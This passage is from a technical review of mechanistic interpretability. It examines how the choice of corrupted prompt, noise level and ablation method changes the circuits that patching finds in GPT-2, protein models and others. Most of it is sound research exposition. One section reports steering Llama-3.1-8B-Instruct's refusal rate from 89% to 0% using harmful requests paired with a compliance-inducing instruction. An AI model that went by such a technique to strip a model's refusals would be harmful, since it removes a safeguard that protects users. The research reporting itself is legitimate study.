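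Noise also supplies no wrong answer to compare with the right one. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for Kinkakuji Temple makes "Kyoto" the natural alternative to "Paris", but adding noise to "Eiffel Tower" doesn't point to any particular city. To calculate a logit difference under noise, Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the swapped prompt. They recommend swaps wherever possible, and noise only when no related word of the right length exists.

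### How much noise

The experimenter must also choose how strong the noise is. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation instead of three barely damaged the answer, leaving too little room to measure the effect of restoring anything. Other kinds of noise at roughly the original strength worked, including noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with even slightly weaker noise than the original, the model may recover the right answer. They credit this to Zhang and Nanda, but Zhang and Nanda used only noise of three standard deviations.

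In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard added noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. At each amplitude, they extracted circuits with a gradient-based approximation of patching. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains. For example, two circuits of 20 edges each that share 12 have 28 distinct edges in total, so their index is 12/28, or about 0.43.

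The components that counted as important changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of around 0.2. Some instability would occur anyway, since the circuits also changed when Méloux and colleagues only resampled the prompts. But they argue that changing the amplitude changes the question from which components respond to a small disturbance to which respond to a large one. They recommend repeating the analysis at several amplitudes.

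Knowing what a landmark is doesn't help a researcher choose between a noise amplitude of 0.2 and one of 2. The amplitude also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Meng and colleagues used 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J, to match the scale of those models' embeddings. With a word swap, the researcher chooses the replacement word for its meaning, and that word determines how far the embedding moves.

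### What a swap isolates, and what it hides

The three changes to the Colosseum prompt, of landmark, language and requested attribute, differ in how easy they are to automate. Swapping the landmark requires a list of landmarks with matching token counts. Changing the attribute requires someone to recognise that "city" is the word that specifies it. Translation changes almost every word and often the number of tokens, so positions in the two runs no longer correspond. Adding noise to one word could be a crude substitute for the landmark or attribute swap, but not for translation, because no single token determines the language of a sentence.

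A swap also misses any component that responds only to what the swapped words have in common. A researcher could add a thousand pairs like Angela Merkel and Joe Biden and still miss a component that responds only to "political leader", because both people are political leaders. Finding it requires a pair in which only one person is a political leader, so the researcher must already have thought of that category.

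Noise can partly avoid this. Blurring "Angela Merkel" removes her identity and probably also the information that she is a politician or even a person. Restoring a component that carries any of this might then have an effect. Zhang and Nanda propose one reason for the higher noise peak in factual recall. Another may be that restoring a state after noise brings back general information that a swap between two landmarks never removes. But the experiment would not show which piece of information made the difference.

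### Pairs made by programs

Once someone has chosen a property, a program can produce the pairs. The simplest way is to reuse a dataset that already separates subjects from relations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used pairs from CounterFact to produce many patching results as training data. Changing the subject does not guarantee a clear change in the next token, so each prompt also lists the permitted answers, and the list is the same for both prompts in a pair. The people who divided the facts into subjects and relations supplied the concept.

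Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, wrote a generator for a harder task. Each puzzle contains symbolic rules and facts, with letters for the facts, and the model must reason step by step to a conclusion. The researchers first measured the probability that four models gave each token of the correct reasoning. Most of the tokens with a probability below 0.8 belonged to three kinds of decision: which fact to use next, whether to stop adding facts, and which rule to apply. The researchers therefore chose what to study partly by where the models were uncertain, although they had already sorted the tokens into six categories of their own.

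The generator then corrupts the prompts using four rules. The table also gives the names the researchers had already chosen for the heads they would find with each rule.

| What the rule changes | Decision it affects | Roles named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the reasoning uses | Which fact to use next | Read fact; select premise |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to stop adding facts | Read rule condition; match rule condition |
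| The condition of one rule | Which rule to apply | Read rule; select rule |
| The search order in the worked examples | Which fact to use next | Read traversal algorithm; implement traversal algorithm |

The two roles within a row differ only in where the researchers patch. A head counts as a reading head if it has a large effect at the altered words, and as a deciding head if it has a large effect at the token just before the decision.

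This design uses all three kinds of knowledge. The rules specify which property to vary. The last rule also assumes that the model picks up a search strategy from its examples, such as breadth-first search, which explores every nearby fact before going deeper. The labels are chosen before anyone knows which heads will receive them. The experiment then locates the heads, which make up about 3% of the total, with the reading heads concentrated in earlier layers than the deciding heads. Disabling these heads sharply reduced scores on standard deduction tests but only slightly reduced scores on a test of general knowledge. This supports the claim that the heads matter for deduction, but does not check each of the eight labels.

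A more general tool is CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They regard the shortage of good prompt pairs as a main reason why circuit research has kept to a few standard tasks. Users can supply a table of data and a template for each half of the pair. If they have only clean prompts, the library can write the corrupted half in several ways, of which three should change the answer:

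- Entity swap finds a named person, place or similar item and substitutes another of the same type.
- Token swap replaces a content word with another single-token word of the same part of speech.
- Role swap uses a grammatical analysis to exchange the doer and the receiver of an action, which would turn "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat chased the dog".

Two further strategies, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant sentence, should leave the answer alone. They serve to test a circuit after its discovery.

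None of these rules refers to landmarks or indirect objects, but each is based on a general idea of what might matter: the identity of things, the choice of words, or who does what to whom. The user still has to pick the idea that suits the task. On "The Colosseum is in the city of", an entity swap could replace "Colosseum" and produce the landmark experiment, while a token swap could replace "city" and produce the attribute experiment. Both are legitimate corruptions, and a researcher who didn't look at the output might not notice which one the program had made.

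CircuitKIT checks its pairs before spending computing time on them, and gives the dataset a green, yellow or red verdict. One check is that both prompts have the same number of tokens. The reason lies in the formula that attribution patching uses to score a connection from component u to component v:

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here x_u is the activation of u on the clean prompt, x′_u is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and the last term is the rate at which the metric L changes with the input to v. The subtraction compares the two prompts position by position, so an extra token near the start of one makes it compare unrelated words at every later position. The library discards such pairs by default.

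Other checks test whether the answer is a single token, whether the model usually gets it right, whether the logit difference is large enough, and whether the pairs are all distinct. Users can also measure how much a corruption changes the model's behaviour and the meaning of the text. These tests catch many useless pairs, but they do not show which property differs, so a dataset that varies the wrong one could still get a green verdict.

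Seth and colleagues tried the template method on a table of 334 records about refusing harmful requests, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The length check removed 69 pairs, about a fifth of the total, leaving 265. This selection was unintended and depended on how the words in each record split into tokens. When they patched everything outside the resulting circuit, it recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and benign requests. The method needed no special code for making pairs, but someone had to decide that harmfulness was the property to vary.

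### Pairs made by a language model

Fixed rules work poorly when different sentences express the same property in different words. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, instead used a large language model, Kimi-K3, to alter the prompts. They studied three reasons why a model might decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For each reason, Kimi-K3 found the decisive phrase in a question, turned it into an empty slot, filled the slot with a phrase of the opposite kind, and checked the result. Removing "2006" from a question about the release of the 2006 film *Casino Royale* makes the question ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. If a question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, replacing the title with that of an invented novel makes the answer impossible for any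 model to know.

They used the pairs for steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, rather than for patching, but the two methods need similar contrasts. The steering vector is the average activation on one set of questions minus the average on the other, so any consistent difference between the sets ends up in it. Earlier work had taken harmful and harmless requests from separate datasets, which may also differ in style or topic. Vectors made from 64 slot-filled pairs for each reason had a larger effect on how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer than vectors made from separately collected questions. Both kinds of vector were tested on the same slot-filled questions, so the comparison may favour the vectors made that way.

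The researchers named the three reasons, and Kimi-K3 identified which words express them. This saves writing a rule for every sentence, but if Kimi-K3 is wrong about what makes a question ambiguous, the pairs will be wrong in the same way. A property that neither the researchers nor Kimi-K3 could recognise would not get a slot.

### Pairs that everyone must share

Two research groups that use different corrupted prompts may find different circuits even if their search methods are equally good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore fixed the corrupted prompt for every example in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Like Wong and colleagues, they hold that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, they point out, the task is to choose the right name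 over a random one, not to produce the right name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition built on the benchmark, describes the same fixed pairs.

Each IOI sentence in MIB comes with eight corruptions. Six are the ones that Wang and colleagues used to separate the name signal from the position signal, and a seventh combines their transformations. The eighth, called ABC, replaces only the second mention of the subject, whereas Wang and colleagues' ABC set replaced all three names. Even within this one benchmark, the choice of pair depends on what the researchers want to find. MIB uses its ABC version to score circuits, and it uses exchanges of the names for methods that look for a specific variable inside the model.

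Fixing the pairs makes the comparison between search methods fair, but it also means that competitors do not choose the contrast. A high score therefore shows that a method can find a circuit for a contrast that experts chose. It is not evidence that the method would help a researcher who did not know which contrast to choose.

### Searching blindly for the smallest change

In all these procedures, a person, a dataset or a language model has some idea of what should differ. One could try to do without any such idea by searching for the smallest change that alters the answer. Let x be the clean prompt, f(x) the model's top prediction, and d(x, x′) the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length have different tokens. The search looks for

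$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \, d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to change one token in a ten-token prompt, and a computer can try them all. Changing two tokens gives over 100 billion possibilities, so searching for changes to two or more tokens would need a shortcut, perhaps using gradients to pick promising replacements.

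The formula doesn't refer to any concept, so the researcher supplies only a prompt and a definition of a changed answer. The result is a valid pair for patching, with the two prompts as similar as possible by this measure. But many pairs may be equally good. For example, in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" turns the answer from "Rome" into "Paris". Changing "city" to "country" turns it into "Italy", and changing "of" to another word may produce an answer that is not a place at all. If every word is one token, each pair has a distance of 1, so the search gives no reason to prefer one over the others, even though patching with them would trace the landmark, the attribute and the grammar respectively.

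Preferring the change that alters the fewest tokens also favours certain experiments. In the IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" is enough to make "John" the answer. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers with this role swap. A search that stops at the smallest successful change would never reach the original ABC design, which changes three names. It would also be unlikely to return the change from "and" to "alongside", because the right answer is still "Mary" afterwards. That change helped Kissane and colleagues work out what the position signal meant.

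Some flips might be accidents. The right answer had an average probability of only 27% in Meng and colleagues' prompts, so on some of them another word may be almost as probable, and an irrelevant edit could make it the top answer. To rule out such cases, the search could accept only edits that produce a wide margin or a particular new answer. It could also accept only natural sentences, to avoid strings that merely confuse the model. But choosing a particular answer requires knowledge of the task, and judging whether a sentence is natural usually requires another language model.

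After a blind search, someone therefore still has to work out which property varied. A person can often tell by looking when "Colosseum" is changed to "Louvre", though even this swap changes the country and the type of building along with the city. For a model that predicts protein structure, the search might return a single changed amino acid. A biologist would then know where the change was, but not which of its properties the model had represented.

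In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models do a similar search by editing their own inputs. A model labels a text, rewrites it as little as possible so that the label should flip, and then labels the new version to see whether it did. The model chooses its edits using whatever it has learned about the task and the label, so the search is not blind. One version makes this explicit by asking the model to identify the main reason for its first answer and then edit the corresponding parts of the text. The last step tests only whether the label flipped, so a model could pass with a mistaken account of the reason.

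## How far the circuit changes when the corrupted prompt changes

A clean prompt usually has many acceptable corrupted prompts. If they all lead to nearly the same circuit, a researcher can pick one without knowing much about the concept. If the circuits differ a great deal, the finding depends partly on which corrupted prompt the researcher chose. Several researchers have kept the clean prompts fixed and varied only the corrupted ones to test how much the circuit changes.

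### A corrupted prompt that keeps the task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found the original circuit for the greater-than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They scored GPT-2 small by subtracting the probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and its average score was 81.7%. They chose corrupted years ending in 01, such as 1701, so that a component that normally makes endings above 32 more likely would instead make endings above 01 more likely, including wrong answers such as 15.

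In the resulting circuit, a few attention heads pass on the start year, and MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. The model kept 89.5% of its score when only the circuit's connections carried information from the normal prompts and the rest of the model received 01 prompts.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, examined this contrast by tracing which components contribute to a single prediction, separately for the original and corrupted prompts. The heads that mattered on the original prompts mattered about as much when the start year ended in 01, and less only when it ended in 00. They attribute this to the model still having to compare numbers after 01, since some endings cannot follow it. They call patching fragile because the choice between two plausible years can change which heads look specific to the task.

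Patching with 01 still found these heads, possibly because a head's output, as with the IOI heads, combines a constant part with one that varies. The constant part would signal that the answer must come after some start year, and the varying part would carry the year itself. Patching from an 01 prompt replaces only the year, so the model still compares numbers but uses the wrong one, which is enough to change the answer and reveal the head.

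Another of Hanna and colleagues' tests fits this account. When they gave 01 prompts to the circuit and normal prompts to the rest of the model, the score fell to −36.6%. A model that had stopped comparing years and gave all hundred endings equal probability would average about −2%. The much lower score would be expected if the model still favoured years soon after the start year, but with 01 as the start year. The 01 contrast therefore locates components that carry the start year, but it can miss components that register only that a comparison is needed.

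A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a corruption has removed the behaviour. The 01 prompts would probably pass CircuitKIT's behavioural check, because they change the output.

The 00 contrast has its own problem, because GPT-2 reads "1700" as one token but splits "1732" into "17" and "32". Changing the year to 1700 therefore either removes a token or creates a sequence that never occurs in ordinary text, so Hanna and colleagues excluded such years from their dataset. Some of the difference that Ferrando and Voita observed may come from the unusual tokens. The two prompts are almost the same as arithmetic, because of the endings GPT-2 might naturally produce, 01 rules out only 01 itself and 00 rules out none. Hanna and colleagues also noticed that how strongly one of these heads attends to the year varies with the year, and that its attention is already rather low at 01.

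### Four ways to break a repeat

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compared corruptions in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to recover it from the other. Their main model, ESM-3, recovered it correctly for 99% of exact repeats in natural proteins and 79% of approximate ones.

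Every corruption changed only the copy without the gap. The table shows the four corruptions that the researchers used to find circuits, applied to the segment KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, where each letter stands for an amino acid.

| Corruption | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar substitutes | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | Replace each amino acid with the one that evolution most readily exchanges for it |
| Dissimilar substitutes | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | Replace half of them with the ones that evolution least readily exchanges for them |
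| Shuffling | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | Keep the same amino acids in a new order |
| Masking | Sixteen blanks | Hide every amino acid |

As a control, the researchers applied the same corruptions to a segment equally far away on the other side of the gap. This did much less damage, so the model was reading the answer from the other copy. Replacing only 20% of that copy had a weaker effect, and they did not use those versions to find circuits.

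For each corruption, the researchers ranked attention heads and MLPs with a gradient-based approximation of patching, then added them in order until the circuit kept 85% of the model's performance. Similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits. The other corruptions gave circuits with most of the same components plus some extra ones, particularly for approximate repeats. A circuit found with one corruption was about as faithful when tested with another.

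They then compared the individual neurons found with two of the corruptions. Shuffling recovered 83.29% of the neurons found with similar substitutes, but 73.5% of those the researchers had matched to a biological concept, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids. These neurons therefore depended somewhat more on the choice of corruption than the others did.

Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it reveals. In tests across corruptions, the small circuits kept working when harsher corruptions replaced everything outside them. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the circuits were small because a mild corruption had left some relevant components unchanged, and so undetected.

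However, all four corruptions destroy the same property in the same place. The researchers also kept only sequences on which the corruption changed the model's prediction, which removed cases where a corruption had failed. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues wrote four corruptions for logic puzzles that altered different elements of the puzzle in order to find different heads. The protein result supports the narrower claim that the means of varying a property matters less once a researcher knows which property to vary. Pomerants and colleagues knew that they were studying repeats, which biologists have had algorithms to detect for decades, and they knew which copy held the answer. Shuffling the letters required no biology, but they needed this knowledge to choose which letters to shuffle.

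### Contrast text that does not match

What happens if the comparison has no planned relation to the behaviour? Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried this while developing a method for steering models away from unwanted behaviour. They do not use patching to find their circuits. They look for links between sparse autoencoder features in different layers, where two features are active together and point in similar directions. Each link e then gets a score:

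$$S(e) = P(e \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(e \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

P is the share of prompts on which the link appears. The 30 highest-scoring links form the circuit, and the steering vectors are averages of its features' directions. The contrast prompts work much like corrupted prompts in patching, because anything equally common in both sets cancels out.

The researchers kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and changed the contrast prompts. They ran the test for toxicity and sycophancy, meaning agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. The table gives the overlap between each new set of links and the original set, as a Jaccard index, and the reduction in the average probability of a toxic or sycophantic response after steering.

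| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Target and contrast prompts both redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

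For toxicity, using general web text as the corrupted prompts replaced nearly all the links in the circuit. Steering still worked, but less well. The new steering vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction). Different sets of links can evidently produce a similar average.

Unrelated text made the method useless for sycophancy because the target prompts were multiple-choice questions, and neither Wikipedia nor ordinary web text has that format. In an invented example, one link responds to multiple-choice questions and appears on all the target prompts, while another responds to sycophancy and appears on 60% of them. If neither appears in Wikipedia text, their scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the format link ranks higher. Enough format links would fill all 30 places. If the contrast prompts are also multiple-choice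 questions, and the sycophancy link appears on 10% of them, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the sycophancy link ranks first.

The reduction also fell from 0.070 to 0.014 with a new sample of the same kind, so format can't be the whole explanation. Saadatinia and colleagues elsewhere treat anything below 0.02 as noise. Redrawing both sets gave a similarly low overlap with the original links (0.22) but kept the full reduction. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low overlap whether the new circuit still works.

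The links also vary when the sets are redrawn from the same kind of text. For toxicity, the overlap was 0.43 after redrawing and 0.36 with Wikipedia text, so sampling variation could explain most of the apparent effect of Wikipedia text. The overlap of 0.07 with general web text is harder to explain by sampling variation. The redrawn figures average only two random draws, so small differences between rows are weak evidence of a real effect.

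The study also covers anger and refusal. For anger, the contrast was text expressing joy. For refusal, the researchers designed a closer match by using the same harmful requests with and without an instruction that gets the model to comply, so the topic is identical in both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the resulting circuit lowered the refusal rate from 89% to 0%. With a vector built from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the rate was 92% at the same nominal strength. Saadatinia and colleagues argue that this vector mostly captures the subject matter. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how many layers they change and how they build their vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrast.

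Unmatched text can be adequate for a behaviour that is visible in the words of the prompt, such as toxicity. For sycophancy, which depends on how an answer relates to an opinion in the question, the researcher had to know at least what else to hold constant.

### The corrupted prompt as one choice among seven

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the corruption and six other choices on the IOI task in GPT-2 small: the search method, the kind of ablation, the metric, the rule for setting circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work, and the four corruptions came from Wang and colleagues' original IOI study. One search method crashed every time. The remaining methods gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

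Mahale's question was whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly used and how many components it involved. The flip rate is the probability that two circuits picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the number of circuits and n_c the number that lead to statement c,

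$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, supported by 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers. The next most common, supported by 28.5%, was that it is mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges.

To separate the choices, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of circuits that had one particular choice in common.

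| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Size rule | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Fixing the corruption lowered the flip rate by 2.2 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 13.8. The corruption may still matter substantially, because the other six choices were free to vary and could cause most of the disagreement without it. Measuring the effect of the corruption alone would require changing it while keeping the other six fixed. Also, experts designed all four corruptions for the same task, and none was as poorly matched to it as Wikipedia text is to a multiple-choice question.

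The corruption had a clearer influence on circuit size. The interaction between the kind of ablation and the corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variance in size, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Some of this interaction may come from the design, because two of the seven kinds of ablation never use the corrupted prompt. Still, the result agrees with the protein study, in which the corruption also changed the circuit's size more than its core.

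Circuit size also complicates Mahale's comparison with chance. For each discovered circuit, Mahale drew random sets with the same number of edges. These random circuits appeared more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but a random set of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small and so always leads to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The discovered circuits' advantage came entirely from circuits of 200 edges or fewer. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits were still more stable, for the same trivial reason.

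Circuits with different edges may not compute different things. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a search on the same task with words of similar frequency, they got different edges each time, but the circuits worked about equally well. They suggest that search methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits. Their tests could detect a real difference. They ran the same tests on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation had shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

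Mahale replies that the IOI circuits were not interchangeable, because they gave right answers on different examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. But about a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these barely beat chance on the task, so little agreement between them is expected. The larger circuits are better evidence. Even those that were right about 95% of the time mostly made their mistakes on different prompts.

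### Causes that are each enough alone

Fixing one choice at a time, as Mahale does, can understate a choice's importance when the other choices are enough to cause disagreement. Patching one component at a time has the same weakness. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it to the theory of causation behind the method. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, one event causally depends on a second if the first happens when the second does and would not have happened without it.

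In the standard counterexample to the counterfactual test for causation, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. By the counterfactual test, neither throw was a cause.

Suppose a neuron B has a value of 10 when only one of two earlier neurons is active, and 10.2 when both are. Ablating one of them lowers B by about 2%, which most searches would ignore. Ablating both takes B to 0. A search that tests components separately would leave both out of the circuit.

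Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. In the rock example, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through empty air. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit appear to work like this. Researchers have found preemption in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in which several components were active together and each was enough on its own to produce the effect. Mueller noted that effects in neural networks usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference.

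Better prompts can solve part of the problem. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a third predict the names of countries. If every prompt mentions both subjects, ablating either neuron has no visible effect because the other still activates the third. A prompt about rivers would activate only the geographical neuron, so ablating it would have a visible effect. But anyone who deliberately writes such a prompt must already suspect two routes to the answer. Mueller's more general advice is to use varied data, which could include a suitable prompt by luck.

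If two components respond to exactly the same things, noising them one at a time won't find them, whatever the prompt. Mueller therefore recommends patching in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do. But denoising finds such components only if the corrupted prompt switches off every sufficient cause. If one stays active, restoring the other changes little. A corruption like the 01 year, which keeps part of the process running, could therefore hide redundant components from denoising too.

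Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a search on this idea. They apply noising and denoising to the same prompt pairs and sort the edges by which direction finds them:

- Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, where a component needs all its inputs.
- Edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, where any one input is enough.
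- Edges that both directions find belong to what they call ADDER gates, where each input makes its own contribution.

They tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search found redundant parts that noising missed. In IOI, the inputs to an OR gate were almost always heads with the same function, and removing one of them had little effect on the output. This is some evidence for the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller had not yet seen confirmed. The sorting depends on the two searches keeping similar numbers of edges. If noising keeps far more, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges.

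OR gates also help explain why circuits vary even when the prompts stay the same. A noising search that tests edges one at a time can drop all but one input to an OR gate without changing the gate's output, so the order of testing decides which edge remains. Over 30 runs with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues' combined method gave more consistent circuits than noising alone. A researcher who gets different edges after changing the corrupted prompt should first check how much the edges change when the search is repeated with the same prompts.

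Preemption is harder to solve by reversing the direction of patching. If a backup head is inactive on the clean prompt, copying its clean activation into the corrupted run restores nothing, because that activation carries no useful information. In practice, researchers can ablate the heads they have already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did when they discovered the backup name movers.

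Without a known component to start from, researchers have to search over sets of components. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and the number grows quickly with set size. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time, based on how much it increases the set's effect. This search can still fail at the first step, because the first of two fully redundant components has almost no effect until the second is added.

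## What random, average and zero replacement remove

So far, someone has always had to write the corrupted prompt, program it or choose a body of text for comparison. Resample ablation appears to make this unnecessary. It replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random from a reference distribution, and nobody has to specify how the two inputs differ. Mean ablation, as in the IOI study, uses the component's average activation over such a distribution, and zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which requires no other inputs.

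With random replacement, the researcher still chooses which property to vary, but does so by choosing the reference distribution instead of the pair of prompts. If every prompt in the distribution repeats a name, the researcher can miss the component that detects repetition, no matter how many prompts they draw. Drawing from ordinary text will reveal it, but mixed in with components that handle grammar, topic and format.

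### What cancels and what remains

Write a(x) for a component's activation on the clean prompt x, and D for the reference distribution. Suppose the rest of the model uses the component linearly, so that it contributes w·a(x) to the output, where w is a fixed set of weights. Replacing a(x) with the activation from a random prompt x′ lowers the output by w·(a(x) − a(x′)). Averaged over many draws, this is

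$$\text{expected effect} = w \cdot \big(a(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]\big)$$

Mean ablation inserts the average directly, so with a linear readout it has the same effect. Zero ablation has the effect w·a(x).

Now split the activation into its constant part c and its varying part v(x), as for the IOI heads. If the clean prompt belongs to D, c appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels:

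$$\text{expected effect} = w \cdot \big(v(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[v(x')]\big)$$

The experiment therefore cannot detect anything that every prompt in D shares with the clean prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) likewise states that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the distribution and keep what is constant. When the clean prompt comes from outside D, as when a researcher ablates IOI prompts with ABC activations, the features that distinguish it from D also contribute to the effect.

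### A flag for a repeated name

In the simplest case, a component outputs 1 if the prompt repeats a name and 0 otherwise. Later layers multiply this flag by 2 and add the result to the logit of the right answer. The clean IOI prompt repeats a name, so the component contributes 2. If a share p of the prompts in D repeat a name, the average flag is p and the expected effect is 2(1 − p).

| Reference distribution | Share that repeat a name | Linear readout, mean or resample | Threshold readout, mean | Threshold readout, resample |
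|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI prompts | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC prompts | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General text | 10% | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |

The component and the clean prompt are the same in every row, but the component looks useless in the first row and important in the second.

The last two columns drop the assumption of linearity. Later layers now add 2 if the flag reaches 1 and nothing otherwise. Mean ablation over general text sets the flag to 0.1, so the whole contribution of 2 disappears. Resampling removes the contribution in nine draws out of ten, for an average effect of 1.8.

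If the threshold is lowered to 0.05, the model behaves exactly as before on real prompts, where the flag is always 0 or 1. But the average flag of 0.1 now triggers the readout, so mean ablation has no effect, while resampling still gives 1.8. Two models that behave identically on all real text thus get opposite results from mean ablation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but become active under an intervention. Resampling a single component gives it a value that occurs on real text, but can still combine that value with activations from the clean prompt in a way that no real text would.

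How much the choice of D matters in practice depends on details such as how the averaging works. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLPs on IOI prompts, once with averages over IOI prompts and once with averages over prompts with random distinct names, as in the ABC set. The average damage over all components was almost the same (a KL divergence of 0.0405 with IOI averages and 0.0412 with random-name averages), although the toy case predicts a large difference for the heads that detect repetition.

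One possible reason is that Li and Janson averaged each token position across all the templates. The repeated name falls at different positions in different templates, so no position has a constant signal for it. When Wang and colleagues averaged within a single template, they lost the heads that detect repetition. There are also few such heads, so they would hardly change an average over 156 components.

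### Where zero falls

Zero ablation doesn't require choosing a reference distribution, but an output of zero does not necessarily mean "no information". Suppose the component outputs 5 when a name is repeated and 3 when it is not, and the readout weight is 1. The gap between the two cases is still 2, so replacing the output with its average over ABC prompts gives an effect of 2, and using its average over general text gives 1.8, as before. Zero ablation gives an effect of 5, of which 3 comes from a constant unrelated to repetition.

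*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats the tests with mean ablation. It averages activations over the task's corrupted inputs, so this check still depends on someone having written suitable corruptions. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) says that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. The paper also tries averages over the whole training set, on the grounds that the overall mean is the best general guess for an unknown value.

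The effect of zero ablation on circuits varies with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to keep its performance when the other components were set to zero than when they were set to their means. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied models that edit strings and found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results for operations on two strings but not on one.

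### The price of a broad reference distribution

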